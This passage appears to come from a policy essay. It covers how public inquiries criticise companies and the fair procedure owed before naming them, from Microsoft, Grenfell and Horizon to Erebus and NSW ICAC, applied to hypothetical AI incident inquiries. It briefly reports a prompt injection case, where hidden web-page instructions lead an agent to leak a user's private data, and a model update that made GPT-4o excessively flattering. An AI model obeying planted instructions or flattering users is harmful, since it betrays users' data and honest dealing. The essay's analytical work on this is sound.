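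### Microsoft and the Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022, brought together officials and outside experts to study major hacking incidents. Its third report went further than the NTSB had with Uber and stated its judgement openly rather than as an explanation.

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They used a stolen signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to certify that a user has logged in, and that lets anyone who holds it forge the certificate. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open business and government accounts too.

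In the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It also concluded that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It gave seven grounds, among them:

- a cascade of avoidable errors by Microsoft;
- Microsoft's failure to notice the theft itself, since a customer, the State Department, had raised the alarm;
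- security controls that other cloud providers had in place and Microsoft did not;
- the company's delay in correcting a false public explanation.

The board could judge Microsoft against other providers without relying on any law. It had interviewed Microsoft's main competitors about their practices, so it could say that comparable companies were already doing what Microsoft had failed to do. The board also relied partly on a separate hack, disclosed in January 2024, which it acknowledged was outside its review. This is a weaker ground for finding fault, because a company could fairly object to criticism over an event that nobody had formally examined.

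Nobody knew how the hackers had obtained the key, and Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses without proving any of them. The board could still find that Microsoft had fallen short. It identified safeguards that would have limited the damage however the key was stolen. If Microsoft had kept replacing its old keys, the stolen one would have stopped working before 2023. If it had not let a consumer key open business accounts, the hackers could not have used the key to reach the State Department. An AI inquiry may be able to reason the same way about a model whose behaviour nobody can explain, if it can identify a safeguard that would have contained the harm.

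The passage on the false explanation comes close to blame. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the key had probably leaked in a file saved when a system crashed. It later realised it had never found such a file, and by November it had told the board the statement was inaccurate. It corrected the statement in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it would. The board called this a "decision not to correct, in a timely manner", and the word "decision" implies that people who knew about the error chose to delay.

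The review depended on Microsoft's voluntary cooperation. Jeff Greene, a former official who helped create the board and later sat on it, explains that it could not compel anyone to cooperate. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) recommends giving it a limited power to do so. The Department of Homeland Security had earlier asked for the board to have subpoena power. According to The Record, the department's undersecretary Rob Silvers, who chaired the Microsoft review, expected that the board would rarely need it. The board's report thanked Microsoft for its full cooperation and also condemned the company's culture.

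Microsoft responded publicly, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told all staff to "Do Security" if they had to choose between security and another priority. Greene credits the board with moving one of the world's most valuable companies to act, though he was judging a body he had helped design. Robert Joyce, another board member, cited Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative as part of its response (Joyce 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*). Microsoft had announced that programme in November 2023, while the review was still under way, so the final report cannot account for all of it.

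In January 2025 the acting homeland security secretary dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees, including the board, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The board was then in the early stages of reviewing the hacking of nine US telecoms companies by another Chinese group. A former member told Axios (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025) that any successors would probably have to start from scratch. The administration had appointed no new members when Greene wrote in September 2025.

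Some in Congress want a replacement that also covers AI. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). If such a board is to criticise powerful companies by name, its members will need more secure terms than their predecessors had.

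### Grenfell Tower and Horizon

British public inquiries have explicitly blamed companies. On 14 June 2017, a fire that spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The inquiry published its final report in September 2024, while the police were still conducting a criminal investigation. It found that one very significant reason the tower had combustible walls was "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation.

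The panel, led by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, then made findings against each manufacturer by name. It found that Arconic, which made the cladding, had "deliberately concealed" from the market how dangerous its panels were when folded into a particular shape. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, had embarked on a "dishonest scheme". It had passed a fire test with the help of added fire-resisting boards and left them out of its description of the test. Kingspan had "knowingly created a false market" in insulation for tall buildings. Words such as "dishonest" and "knowingly" describe states of mind, and a panel needs documents and witnesses to support them. The inquiry had years of internal emails, test reports and presentations, and it questioned many of the people who had written them. But some people from Arconic's French company refused to testify, citing French law,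 and the inquiry could not force them. This limit would matter for AI inquiries, because the developer is often in another country.

Arconic denied that it had concealed anything or sold an unsafe product. Kingspan accepted that it had behaved badly in the past but said that its insulation, a small part of what was on the tower, had not caused the tragedy. A company can deserve severe criticism for conduct that made no difference to the disaster. A report should say so clearly when that is the case, or readers will assume that the worst-behaved company did the most harm.

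The Post Office Horizon inquiry is a closer parallel to an AI inquiry, because the product at fault was software. Fujitsu supplied Horizon, the accounting system that Britain's Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. Bugs in the system made money appear to be missing. The Post Office demanded that the people who ran its branches repay the shortfalls and prosecuted many of them, and more than 900 were convicted based on Horizon's figures.

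Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, published the first volume of its report on 8 July 2025. It covers the human cost and the compensation schemes, and leaves the full account of how Horizon failed and who was responsible to later volumes. But to explain the suffering, he had to address what people knew about Horizon's faults. He was satisfied that a number of Post Office employees "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the original system was capable of error. He also found that some employees of both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew that bugs in the later version could produce losses that were not real. The wording of the first finding covers both knowing choice and carelessness, which is useful when an inquiry is sure that one of them applies but can't yet prove which.

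The Horizon case also shows how responsibility can be split between the company that builds a system and the one that uses it. Fujitsu's software produced the false figures, and its staff gave evidence in support of prosecutions, but the Post Office decided to prosecute. Fujitsu's European head told Members of Parliament in January 2024 that the company had a moral obligation to contribute to compensation. No court had ordered it to pay the victims, so this was a form of accountability without legal liability.

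### How far a commission may go

Canada's Supreme Court distinguished blame from legal liability in 1997. In the early 1980s, more than a thousand Canadians contracted HIV from transfusions and blood products, and many more contracted hepatitis C. In 1993 the federal government appointed a judge, Horace Krever, to find out how the blood system had failed. On the last scheduled day of hearings, in December 1995, his commission sent confidential notices of possible misconduct to 95 people, companies and governments. Several of those notified, including the Canadian Red Cross Society, went to court to stop him from making findings of misconduct.

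They lost. Justice Peter Cory, writing for a unanimous court, reasoned that a commission's conclusions are findings of fact and opinion with no legal consequences, and that an inquiry barred from saying anything adverse could not do its job. He allowed a commissioner to go a long way, on conditions that tighten with severity:

- A commissioner may find any facts needed to explain or support the recommendations, even if they damage someone's reputation.
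- A commissioner may find a failure to meet a standard of conduct, as long as it is clear that the standard is not a legally binding one.
- A commissioner may find misconduct if the purpose of the inquiry requires it, and only after treating the people concerned fairly.
- A commissioner may not determine civil or criminal liability, and should try to avoid the vocabulary that courts use for it.

Cory also suggested that commissions open their reports with a notice that nothing in them amounts to a finding of liability. The NTSB's disclaimer is similar, and the coverage of Uber suggests that such notices mostly reassure lawyers.

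In the hospital case, the ruling would permit the shortfall sentence, because a company's own policy is not a law. It would probably permit the blame sentence too, if the commission had been asked to explain why the update went out. The commission would have to drop "negligent" because civil courts use that word, and "reckless" would be risky because criminal courts use it. The ruling binds only Canadian commissions, and a British panel has somewhat more freedom under the Inquiries Act.

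### Why fault is harder to establish for AI

An AI inquiry can often establish easily that a system caused harm, but it is harder to establish that the developer fell short, or did so deliberately. The wording of the finding is rarely the obstacle.

To find that a company fell short, an inquiry needs a standard to judge it by. The Grenfell panel could judge the tower's architects by what a reasonably competent architect would have done, because architecture is an old profession with training, codes and a register. There is no comparable agreement on how many dosing tests an AI agent needs before an update, or how closely a company should watch 700 agents at once. The NTSB met an early form of this problem in Tempe, where it criticised regulators for the lack of federal standards for automated driving. A panel can instead compare a developer with its competitors, as the Cyber Safety Review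 Board did, but that won't show fault if the whole industry skips the same precaution.

Causes are also spread among several parties. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides them into system factors, such as training and the developer's standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information an agent is given; and cognitive errors, in which the agent misreads or misjudges something. In the paper's example, an agent sends a user's private information to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions. The developer could have filtered the page's text better, and the deployer could have kept the agent away from such sites. In the hospital case, the update made the agent prone to miscount, an ambiguous layout on the charts triggered the miscounts, and pharmacists who had come to trust the agent approved the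 orders with little scrutiny.

Each party will blame the others. An inquiry can ask separately whether each one did what it should have done, and may find that none did. It doesn't have to divide responsibility for the deaths among them, as a court dividing damages might. That makes the task easier, but the panel still has to find a standard for judging the developer.

Sometimes the developer doesn't know what caused an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which concluded that several changes to training, "which had looked beneficial individually", might have combined to produce the effect. It is hard to call any of these changes careless when each looked sensible on its own, though a panel could still ask why nobody had tested them together.

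Hindsight also makes it harder to judge fault fairly. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 with a case about a city deciding whether to guard a riverside property against flooding. About three-quarters of the participants who judged the decision in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution. Most of those who learned that a flood had followed thought the city negligent for not taking it. Telling people to disregard what they knew of the outcome made no significant difference. OpenAI's hindsight defence over the Hugging Face attack therefore deserves a proper answer, which a panel can give only from records made before the attack.

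In the Tempe report, the board relied on evidence that Uber already knew pedestrians might be in the road, rather than arguing that it should have foreseen this because one had died there. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had met people crossing between junctions, and the company's training course taught operators to expect them. Yet Uber had designed a system that took no account of this danger.

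AI behaviour is also hard to reproduce, because a language model may give different answers to the same request. Suppose the hospital agent doubles one order in 500. If investigators replay an order 100 times, they have about an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.998 multiplied by itself 100 times), and they need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. They may not be able to run the agent at all, either because the developer has replaced the model or because nobody will let them, as with the research model in the Hugging Face attack. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs and system documentation for investigators, including the written reasoning that many agents produce as they work.

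The news media seldom fill these gaps. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from press reports. They found that having an identifiable company to hold responsible was not associated with more accountability. Many incidents drew little or no formal response even though a large technology firm had both built and run the system. They caution that the sample is not representative. They also describe the Tempe crash as an unusual case, in which outsiders could learn about an AI failure in depth because official investigators had published the details.

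### Holding a developer to its own policy

Many developers publish what they will test, and when, in their safety policies. An inquiry can address several of these difficulties by asking whether the developer followed its own policy, rather than what a reasonable developer would have done.

When a panel judges a company against its own policy, the company chose the standard before anything went wrong, so it cannot complain that the panel invented the rule afterwards. Hindsight has little effect on the finding, because the policy either required the test or it didn't. The panel doesn't need to explain why the model misbehaved, and the developer cannot defend skipping a test by pointing to the pharmacists' mistakes. The NTSB used this kind of evidence when it compared Uber's rules on phones and drug tests with the company's patchy enforcement of them.

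But breaking a policy does not necessarily cause the harm that follows. If the skipped test consisted of 200 orders and the agent doubles one order in 500, the test would have caught the fault only about a third of the time. The report could truthfully say that the developer fell short of its policy, but the deaths would probably have happened anyway. An honest report would include both facts, since readers who see only the first will believe the developer could have saved the patients by following its own rules.

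Judging companies only by their own promises also rewards those that promise little. Nobody can show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate testing", and a developer with no policy cannot breach one. The most careful companies would be the easiest to fault, and their lawyers would advise them to promise less. The NTSB avoided this problem by criticising Uber's self-driving unit for the rules it lacked as well as those it neglected. The unit had no formal safety plan and no manager devoted solely to safety. But to say that a company should have had a policy, a panel must go back to an outside standard, such as the safety management systems that the NTSB borrowed from aviation. The standard need not be exact, because people can more easily agree that a developer of hospital software should have some rule about testing updates than agree on the rule.

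California's SB 53 may complicate the method further. It requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it, and the attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. The law would not cover a dosing error. But where it does apply, a panel that finds a developer broke its own framework comes very close to finding that it broke the law, which the Canadian court told commissions not to do. A panel in that position would do better to write that the company did not run the test, and leave any legal consequences to the attorney general.

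A published policy is least useful for assigning blame. It can prove that the developer should have run the dosing tests, but it can't show why they weren't run. A manager may have cancelled them to save a week, an engineer may have forgotten them, or a scheduling tool may have dropped them without alerting anyone. These are very different accusations, and the panel will need the developer's emails to choose between them.

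## Fair procedure before a name is published

Before a panel publishes a criticism, it should let the company answer it. Courts in Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Canada require some version of this, but they differ over how much the company must see first. Britain has the most detailed procedure, in rules 13 to 16 of *The Inquiry Rules 2006*, which bind inquiries under the Inquiries Act.

### From draft to publication

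Suppose the chair of a British inquiry into the hospital deaths has drafted the sentence about the skipped dosing tests. Under Rule 13, the chair may not publish explicit or significant criticism of a person without first sending them a warning letter and giving them a reasonable opportunity to respond. The rule also protects companies, even those that took no part in the inquiry.

Under the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Protocol on Warning Letters* (2025), staff give likely recipients about four weeks' notice of a warning letter where possible. The letter must state the proposed criticism, the facts that the chair thinks support it, and the evidence for those facts. A letter to the hospital developer would probably cite its testing policy, the record of the release on 2 March and a test log with no entry for that version. Under the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Protocol for Warning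 Letters*, the chair may enclose copies of the evidence but doesn't have to.

Until the report is published, the recipient must keep the letter secret, including the fact that it received one. It may show the letter to its lawyers, and an individual recipient may show it to a line manager. To show it to anyone else, the recipient must apply for a waiver and explain why that person needs to see it. Secrecy protects the developer because the chair may still drop the criticism. But it can also make the criticism harder for an AI company to answer. The engineers who handled the release are the people most likely to know, for example, that a second team ran the tests and stored the results elsewhere, and the company needs a waiver to show them the letter.

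The letter sets a deadline for the reply. The chair considers every response, but the Covid inquiry does not tell recipients whether their responses will lead to changes, so the developer may not find out until publication. The chair can keep, soften, drop or toughen the sentence, though a harsher version normally needs another letter. Rule 16 bars the panel from giving evidence more or less weight because it sent somebody a warning.

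Leaving all of this to the end is risky. In its *Statement of Approach*, the Infected Blood Inquiry promised to raise significant criticisms earlier, in requests for written statements and in questions to witnesses, so that the final letters would contain few surprises and need only short replies. It also warned that the chair might reject evidence held back until that stage as lacking credibility. Criticism can also do damage during the hearings, long before the report, so the Lampard Inquiry's *Protocol on Rule 13 Warning Letters and the Opportunity to Respond Process* adds a separate procedure for certain people whom other witnesses have criticised.

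### Where the duty came from

Lawyers sometimes call warning letters "Salmon letters", after Lord Justice Salmon, who chaired a royal commission on tribunals of inquiry in 1966. The more common name for the process is Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell. Government inspectors began investigating his company Pergamon Press in 1969, and its directors refused to answer questions without some of the protections of a trial. In 1970 the Court of Appeal refused to impose those protections, but it held that inspectors had to act fairly and give people a chance to answer before criticising them, though an outline of the charge would usually be enough.

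The inspectors reported in 1971 that Maxwell could not be relied on to run a publicly quoted company properly. He sued, arguing that they should have shown him their tentative conclusions, and lost again in 1974. Maxwellisation, the process named after him, therefore gives people more protection than the courts gave him. Andrew Green, a barrister who reviewed the process for Parliament in 2016 with Fraser Campbell, blamed this on "an overabundance of caution" among inquiry chairs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). As Green and Campbell read the law, a person must have a fair opportunity to respond before publication, but a chair who has already put a point to a witness does not have to put it to them again.

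The chair of a New Zealand inquiry gave no warning before making the most famous accusation in his report, and the courts rejected it. On 28 November 1979, an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. Peter Mahon, the judge who led the royal commission, found that the airline had changed the route in the aircraft's navigation computer without telling the crew. He also accused airline witnesses of "an orchestrated litany of lies" and ordered the airline to pay $150,000 towards the cost of the inquiry.

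Mahon had not said which witnesses he meant. According to *Legal process* on erebus.co.nz, the prime minister publicly challenged him to name the liars, and the airline's chief executive resigned. Leaving out the names made the accusation no fairer, because it put every witness from the airline's management under suspicion.

The Court of Appeal quashed the costs order, and in October 1983 the Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, dismissed Mahon's appeal. *Rules of natural justice*, a summary of the judgment in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, gives two rules. An investigator must base a finding on evidence with "some probative value", meaning evidence that logically tends to prove the point. The investigator must also listen fairly to any evidence or argument against the finding that the people affected would have wanted to present if they had known that the finding might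 be made. The second rule is the reason for warning letters, because people cannot answer an accusation they don't know about.

The judges thought Mahon had broken both rules. They accepted that the airline's management had made "inexcusable blunders" and some executive pilots had given false evidence about low flying in Antarctica, but according to erebus.co.nz's *Privy Council Judgement* they found no proof of an organised plan to deceive. Mahon objected that New Zealand lawyers had never heard of a duty to warn witnesses that a judge might not believe them. He had a point, since trial judges disbelieve witnesses every day without notice. But Mahon had also found that the witnesses conspired, and nobody had put that allegation to them.

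The Privy Council attributed the failure largely to lack of time. Under the original deadline, Mahon had little more than four months after his preliminary hearing to investigate in several countries and write a report. He gave up a plan for witnesses to submit written statements in advance, so the evidence came out piecemeal, and the judges thought this had influenced his view of the airline. Governments will also want quick answers after a serious AI incident.

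In Australia, the High Court settled in 1992 that damage to reputation is enough to trigger the duty of fair procedure. Queensland's Criminal Justice Commission had recommended keeping Len Ainsworth, a maker of poker machines, and his companies out of the state's gaming industry. They first heard of the report after it was public. Survive Law's *Ainsworth v Criminal Justice Commission (1992) 175 CLR 564* quotes Justice Brennan calling personal reputation "an interest which should not be damaged by an official finding" without a full and fair chance to respond. For an AI developer, the most important part of the case is that Ainsworth's company won along with him.

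The law is less settled on how much evidence the target may see. According to Creyke, in *Procedural Fairness in Tribunals and Commissions of Inquiry*, Australian investigators must give enough detail for a person to understand and answer the case, but they need not reveal how they have evaluated the evidence, and they can refuse cross-examination. Some statutes require more disclosure. In *AB (a pseudonym) v Independent Broad-based Anti-corruption Commission* (2024), Victoria's integrity commission had sent a senior official a redacted draft of its report but refused to hand over the evidence behind its proposed findings. The High Court of Australia held that Victoria's legislation entitled the official to a chance to answer the substance of that evidence as well as the findings. The law firm Maddocks notes that this can go beyond what judge-made law requires.

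### Weaker protection in the United States and at Strasbourg

American constitutional law gives a company much less procedural protection. In *Hannah v Larche* (1960), Louisiana voting registrars objected that the federal Commission on Civil Rights would not tell them who had accused them of discriminating against Black voters, or let them cross-examine their accusers. The Supreme Court sided with the commission because it only gathered facts and could not decide anyone's legal rights.

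*Jenkins v McKeithen* (1969) reached the opposite result. Louisiana had set up a commission to investigate crimes in labour relations and announce whether there was probable cause to believe that named people had committed them. The leading opinion treated such an announcement as close to a verdict of guilt, and held that the accused should be able to confront and cross-examine the witnesses against them, within limits.

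Then, in *Paul v Davis* (1976), the court considered a flyer of "active shoplifters" that police had sent to shopkeepers in Louisville, Kentucky. It included Edward Davis, who had not been convicted. In a ruling nearly opposite to *Ainsworth*, the justices held that harm to reputation alone does not trigger the constitutional right to due process. Davis would also have had to lose something more tangible, such as a job or a legal right.

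An American board that reported on AI incidents would therefore owe developers little procedural protection beyond what Congress or its own rules required. A board that mainly explained failures would resemble the one in *Hannah*, but if it existed to announce which companies had committed crimes, it would be closer to the one in *Jenkins*, and a court might require something more like a trial.

The European Court of Human Rights also rejected a complaint from people whom an official report had accused. In 1990 the British government published a report by inspectors on the Fayed brothers' takeover of House of Fraser, the group that owned Harrods. According to The Independent, the inspectors accused the brothers of dishonestly representing their origins, wealth and business interests. The brothers complained that they could not properly challenge this in court. In *Fayed v United Kingdom*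 (1994), the court held that the guarantee of a fair trial did not apply to the inquiry because the inspectors had not "determined" anyone's right to a good reputation. According to Tan (1994), in *Law Report*, the court also accepted the limits on suing over the findings because of the public interest in the inspection system. The inspectors still had to meet the duty of fairness that English judges had laid down for Maxwell.

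### How sure an inquiry has to be

A criminal court convicts only if it is sure, while a civil court treats a fact as proved if it is more likely than not. The Inquiries Act sets no standard of proof. The Privy Council's requirement of evidence with "some probative value" is only the minimum for a finding to be lawful, and a panel could meet that minimum and still be more likely wrong than right.

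Lord Saville, who chaired the inquiry into the Bloody Sunday shootings of 1972 in Northern Ireland, ruled in 2004 that his panel could state how confident it was of each conclusion without adopting the criminal or civil standard of proof, as long as the evidence justified that degree of confidence and the people concerned had had a chance to answer. Sir Robert Owen took this approach in his 2016 report on the poisoning in London of Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer. He was sure that two named men had poisoned Litvinenko, and concluded that President Putin had "probably" approved the operation.

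An inquiry can state how confident it is because it does not have to convict or acquit. A judge who is 70% sure must still find for one side, but a panel can say that it is fairly confident and explain what would change its mind. That would suit AI incidents, where investigators may be certain that an agent doubled the doses but much less certain why. However, many readers will forget the "probably", and a panel might use the word to publish a suspicion that it should have left out.

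An accusation made up of several claims can fail the civil standard even when each claim meets it. Suppose a panel is considering whether the hospital developer's managers knew nobody had run the tests, released the update anyway, and did so to meet a delivery date. If the panel is 75% confident of each of the three claims, and they are independent, it should be only about 42% confident of the whole accusation (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). A careful panel would separate the claims and give its confidence in each.

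### What judicial review can correct

A company can seldom get a court to rule that a finding against it was wrong. Jeremy Kirk, a judge of the New South Wales Court of Appeal, explains in *Judicial Review of Integrity Bodies* that courts consider whether an investigating body stayed within its legal powers, not whether its conclusions were right. The outcome of a challenge therefore does not necessarily show whether the finding was correct.

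Some challenges concern the inquiry's remit. In Australia or Britain, an inquiry might face one for relying on an incident it had not been asked to review, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did with a second Microsoft hack. Others concern how the inquiry was conducted, including bias. In 2024 a judge in Canberra found that an appearance of bias by Walter Sofronoff, the head of an inquiry, had tainted several of its report's conclusions about Shane Drumgold, the city's former chief prosecutor. A court might well find the same appearance of bias if the chair of an AI inquiry called a company reckless before hearing its answers, as Senator Hawley did with OpenAI.

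Challenges to the conclusions themselves rarely succeed. The company has to show that the panel misunderstood the law, had no evidence, or reasoned in a way that no sensible panel could. The former premier Gladys Berejiklian lost on all 13 of her grounds against NSW ICAC in 2024.

Winning a court challenge may not repair much of the harm. Kirk writes that a report is legally "worthless" if the inquiry behind it was unfair. But a court usually has nothing to quash, because the report had no legal effect in the first place. Ainsworth got a declaration that the commission had treated him unfairly, and the judges hoped only that it "may redress some of the harm done". In the Erebus case the court could quash the costs order, but Lawlink (2020) points out that nobody ever set aside the words "an orchestrated litany of lies", which remain in the official report.

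Some people have proposed a full appeal on the merits. Kirk thinks this would be a poor use of resources, since it would only replace one body's opinion with another's. That argument is persuasive for a question such as whether a politician breached public trust, but less so for a finding that an update made an agent double its doses, because a second team could run the agent again and might show that the first team was wrong. The NTSB already lets people with a direct interest in an accident petition it to reconsider its findings if they have new evidence or can show that the board made a mistake.

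### How much delay fairness causes

Warning letters have a bad reputation in Britain mainly because of the report on HBOS, a bank that failed in 2008. Regulators published the report in November 2015, after spending about 14 months consulting the people it criticised, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee commissions Maxwellisation*. Green told the committee that the regulators received about 1,425 representations in the first round and then had to hold a second, partly because they had strengthened some of the criticisms.

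But of the ten financial reports Green examined, only the HBOS report had a disproportionate delay, and he suspected that the trouble had started earlier. The regulators had sent people extracts from the draft without the documents behind them, then released 71 documents after individual requests. Witnesses might have disputed less if they had seen more at the start. However, Green had not audited the HBOS review, and he declined to say how long the process should have taken.

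Other chairs have complained about the rules. Sir Robert Francis, who led a public inquiry into poor care at Stafford Hospital, told a House of Lords committee that they had added at least six months, according to JUSTICE's *When Things Go Wrong*. Lord Justice Leveson, who investigated the press, said that he would effectively still have been at work if he had followed rule 15 to the letter. These are the chairs' own estimates, and chairs have an interest in blaming the rules. Six months would also account for only about a tenth of the average length of recent statutory inquiries, which the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) puts at nearly five years.

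The letters also have benefits. Ten of the 12 report authors in Green's review who had consulted the people they criticised found doing so generally helpful, for instance in correcting factual mistakes. Green also saw little evidence that lawyers used the process to negotiate criticisms out of reports. He thought 21 days was usually enough for a reply.

In 2014 a House of Lords committee recommended revoking rules 13 to 15, and Green and Campbell agreed in 2016. Chairs would still have had a legal duty to be fair, but could have limited their letters to people who had not yet had a chance to respond. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, wanted to drop the compulsory warning but keep the chair's power to send one and the rules on what a letter must contain. A second Lords committee decided in 2024 that better guidance would be enough. The government replied in February 2025 without committing to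 change the law on inquiries. New Zealand's Inquiries Act is already close to what the reformers want. It requires only that people know the matters behind a proposed finding and have had a chance to respond at some point in the inquiry.

### What an AI developer is owed

Some would say that a company like OpenAI needs less protection than an ordinary witness. It has lawyers and a publicity department, and journalists will report its reply. It also has less to lose in one respect, because damage to a company's commercial reputation lacks the moral dimension of damage to a person's, as the European Court of Human Rights held in *Uj v Hungary* (2011). British practice already reflects some of this. The Covid inquiry does not generally pay the legal costs of "substantial bodies", and Campbell told the Treasury Committee that how much material a witness should see depends partly on how sophisticated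 the witness is.

These are good reasons to give a large developer less money and less explanation, and perhaps less time, but they don't justify publishing without hearing from it. A publicity department can't rebut a finding based on hospital records the company has never seen. A hearing also serves the patients' families, who need an accurate report, and Campbell stressed this public interest in accuracy. Many AI developers are also small. A ten-person start-up may have no more means of defending itself than an individual, and if a report blames its "engineering lead", people in the field will know who that is.

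Developers should arguably also get more than the usual letter, because some findings depend on experiments. Suppose the panel replays an order 1,500 times, sees three doubled doses and concludes that the update was defective. The panel's own set-up could have caused the errors, for example if it fed the agent charts in a layout that the hospitals never used. An outline of the charge would not reveal that. The developer would need the exact inputs, the settings, the version of the model and enough time to repeat the test.

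Aviation rules don't entitle anyone to a rerun, but they come close. Annex 13 gives the countries that took part in an investigation 60 days to comment on the draft report, compared with Green's 21. The investigators must then amend the draft or, if the country wishes, attach its comments to the report. Manufacturers can object through the country where they designed or built the aircraft, and their engineers have often attended the tests.

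A rerun makes sense only for findings that rest on a test. If the criticism is that the developer broke its own policy, the answer is in the company's records, and three weeks should be enough. The panel could share its experimental method when it runs the experiments instead of waiting for the draft, which would also prevent the kind of backlog that delayed the HBOS report. But someone other than the developer should hold a frozen copy of the model. Otherwise, nobody outside the company can tell whether a clean rerun came from the version that overdosed the patients.

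## Findings by integrity and royal commissions, and their effect on the people named

An inquiry can show a developer all its evidence, let it repeat the tests, and then publish a criticism that no court will confirm or overturn. Australian officials have faced that possibility since the late 1980s. The country's integrity commissions differ in what they may call a person and whether they may publish anything. Their disputes are the best available record of how official criticism without a trial affects people.

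### How someone can be corrupt without a crime

New South Wales' *Independent Commission Against Corruption Act 1988* governs NSW ICAC, the best-known of these commissions, and sets two tests for corrupt conduct. The first is broad and covers dishonest or biased use of public office and any breach of public trust by an official. The second requires that the conduct could amount to a crime, a disciplinary offence, reasonable grounds for dismissing the official or, for ministers and members of parliament, a substantial breach of a code of conduct. A minister can therefore meet both tests without breaking any criminal law. Since 2015 ICAC has been able to make a finding only if the corrupt conduct is "serious", which the Act does not define.

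The Act also forbids ICAC to declare that a named person has committed an offence. Prosecutors often can't bring charges over the same conduct because they can't use some of the evidence available to ICAC. A witness before ICAC must answer even if the answer is incriminating, and in exchange prosecutors generally cannot use it against that witness. If a treasurer admits under questioning that she approved a grant to please a friend, ICAC can base its finding on the admission, but a prosecutor has to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt from other evidence, such as emails and other witnesses' testimony.

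Other Australian commissions can use milder terms. The Northern Territory's commission can find that a person or public body engaged in "improper conduct", according to ICAC NT's *Public inquiry investigation reports*. Victoria's commission may not state that a named person has committed an offence, and because Victorian law defines corrupt conduct as conduct that would be a crime, it can seldom call an individual corrupt. If a minister approved a grant for a secret partner's electorate, the Victorian commission could describe the approval and the concealment, while NSW ICAC could also find the minister's conduct corrupt.

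### Greiner, Berejiklian and Carne

Nick Greiner, a Liberal premier of New South Wales, fought for the creation of ICAC and later lost office because of one of its findings. In 1992 his government gave a public service job to Terry Metherell, an independent member of parliament, whose resignation opened up a seat that Greiner's party expected to win back. Greiner said this was politics. ICAC found that he had been "technically corrupt", as McKinnell (2024) puts it in *Former NSW premier Gladys Berejiklian fails to overturn ICAC's serious corruption conduct*. The independents his minority government relied on would not keep him in office, so he resigned within days.

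About two months later the state's Court of Appeal declared the finding a nullity. As Kirk explains, ICAC had relied on the part of the Act about reasonable grounds for dismissal, which is hard to apply to a premier. The majority held that ICAC had to identify and apply standards that the law already recognised, and could not create its own. The court decided that ICAC had no power to make the finding. It did not decide that the job offer was proper, so McKinnell goes too far in writing that the court cleared Greiner of wrongdoing. Greiner did not get his office back. Parliament later added codes of conduct to the Act, which gave ICAC a written standard for judging ministers.

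A panel that made up a testing standard for AI agents and then condemned a developer for failing to meet it would face the same objection, and a court's correction might come too late to help the developer.

Gladys Berejiklian's case depended partly on that written standard. She had an undisclosed relationship with Daryl Maguire, the member for Wagga Wagga, from 2015 to 2020, while she was treasurer and then premier. During the relationship she supported a $5.5 million grant to a clay target shooting association and a $10 million grant to a music conservatorium, both in his electorate. ICAC played secretly recorded phone calls between the two at its hearings. In June 2023 it published a report of almost 700 pages, with five findings of serious corrupt conduct against her. She had resigned in October 2021, when ICAC announced that it was investigating her, nearly 21 months before it made any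 finding.

Berejiklian then challenged the findings in court. Neilson (2024) describes two of her arguments in *Why a court upheld Berejiklian’s corruption findings*. Her barrister said there was no evidence that the relationship had influenced her decisions, but the judges pointed to evidence that she knew of her duty to disclose conflicts of interest and deliberately did not do so. The barrister also said it was illogical for ICAC to find serious corruption while being unable to suggest charges. The judges saw no inconsistency, because the rules of evidence bind criminal courts and not ICAC, and no prosecutor could have used her testimony.

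Gladys Berejiklian lost her court challenge to ICAC's findings by two judges to one in July 2024. The judges disagreed only about the effect of an expired appointment. Ruth McColl, a former judge, ran the hearings as an assistant commissioner. Her term ended in October 2022, but ICAC kept her on as a consultant, and she delivered a full draft of the report in February 2023. According to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Decisions of Interest* (2024), the dissenting judge thought ICAC had in effect let a consultant decide which witnesses to believe. All three judges rejected the other 12 grounds. If one more judge had agreed with the dissent, the findings might have been overturned without any new evidence about the grants.

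Berejiklian had by then become a senior executive at Optus, a telecoms company. Kirk observes that an adverse finding makes it harder for some people to find work, while others seem to recover. His example of recovery is a man who tried and failed to stop an ombudsman publishing a critical report, and led a royal commission a few years later.

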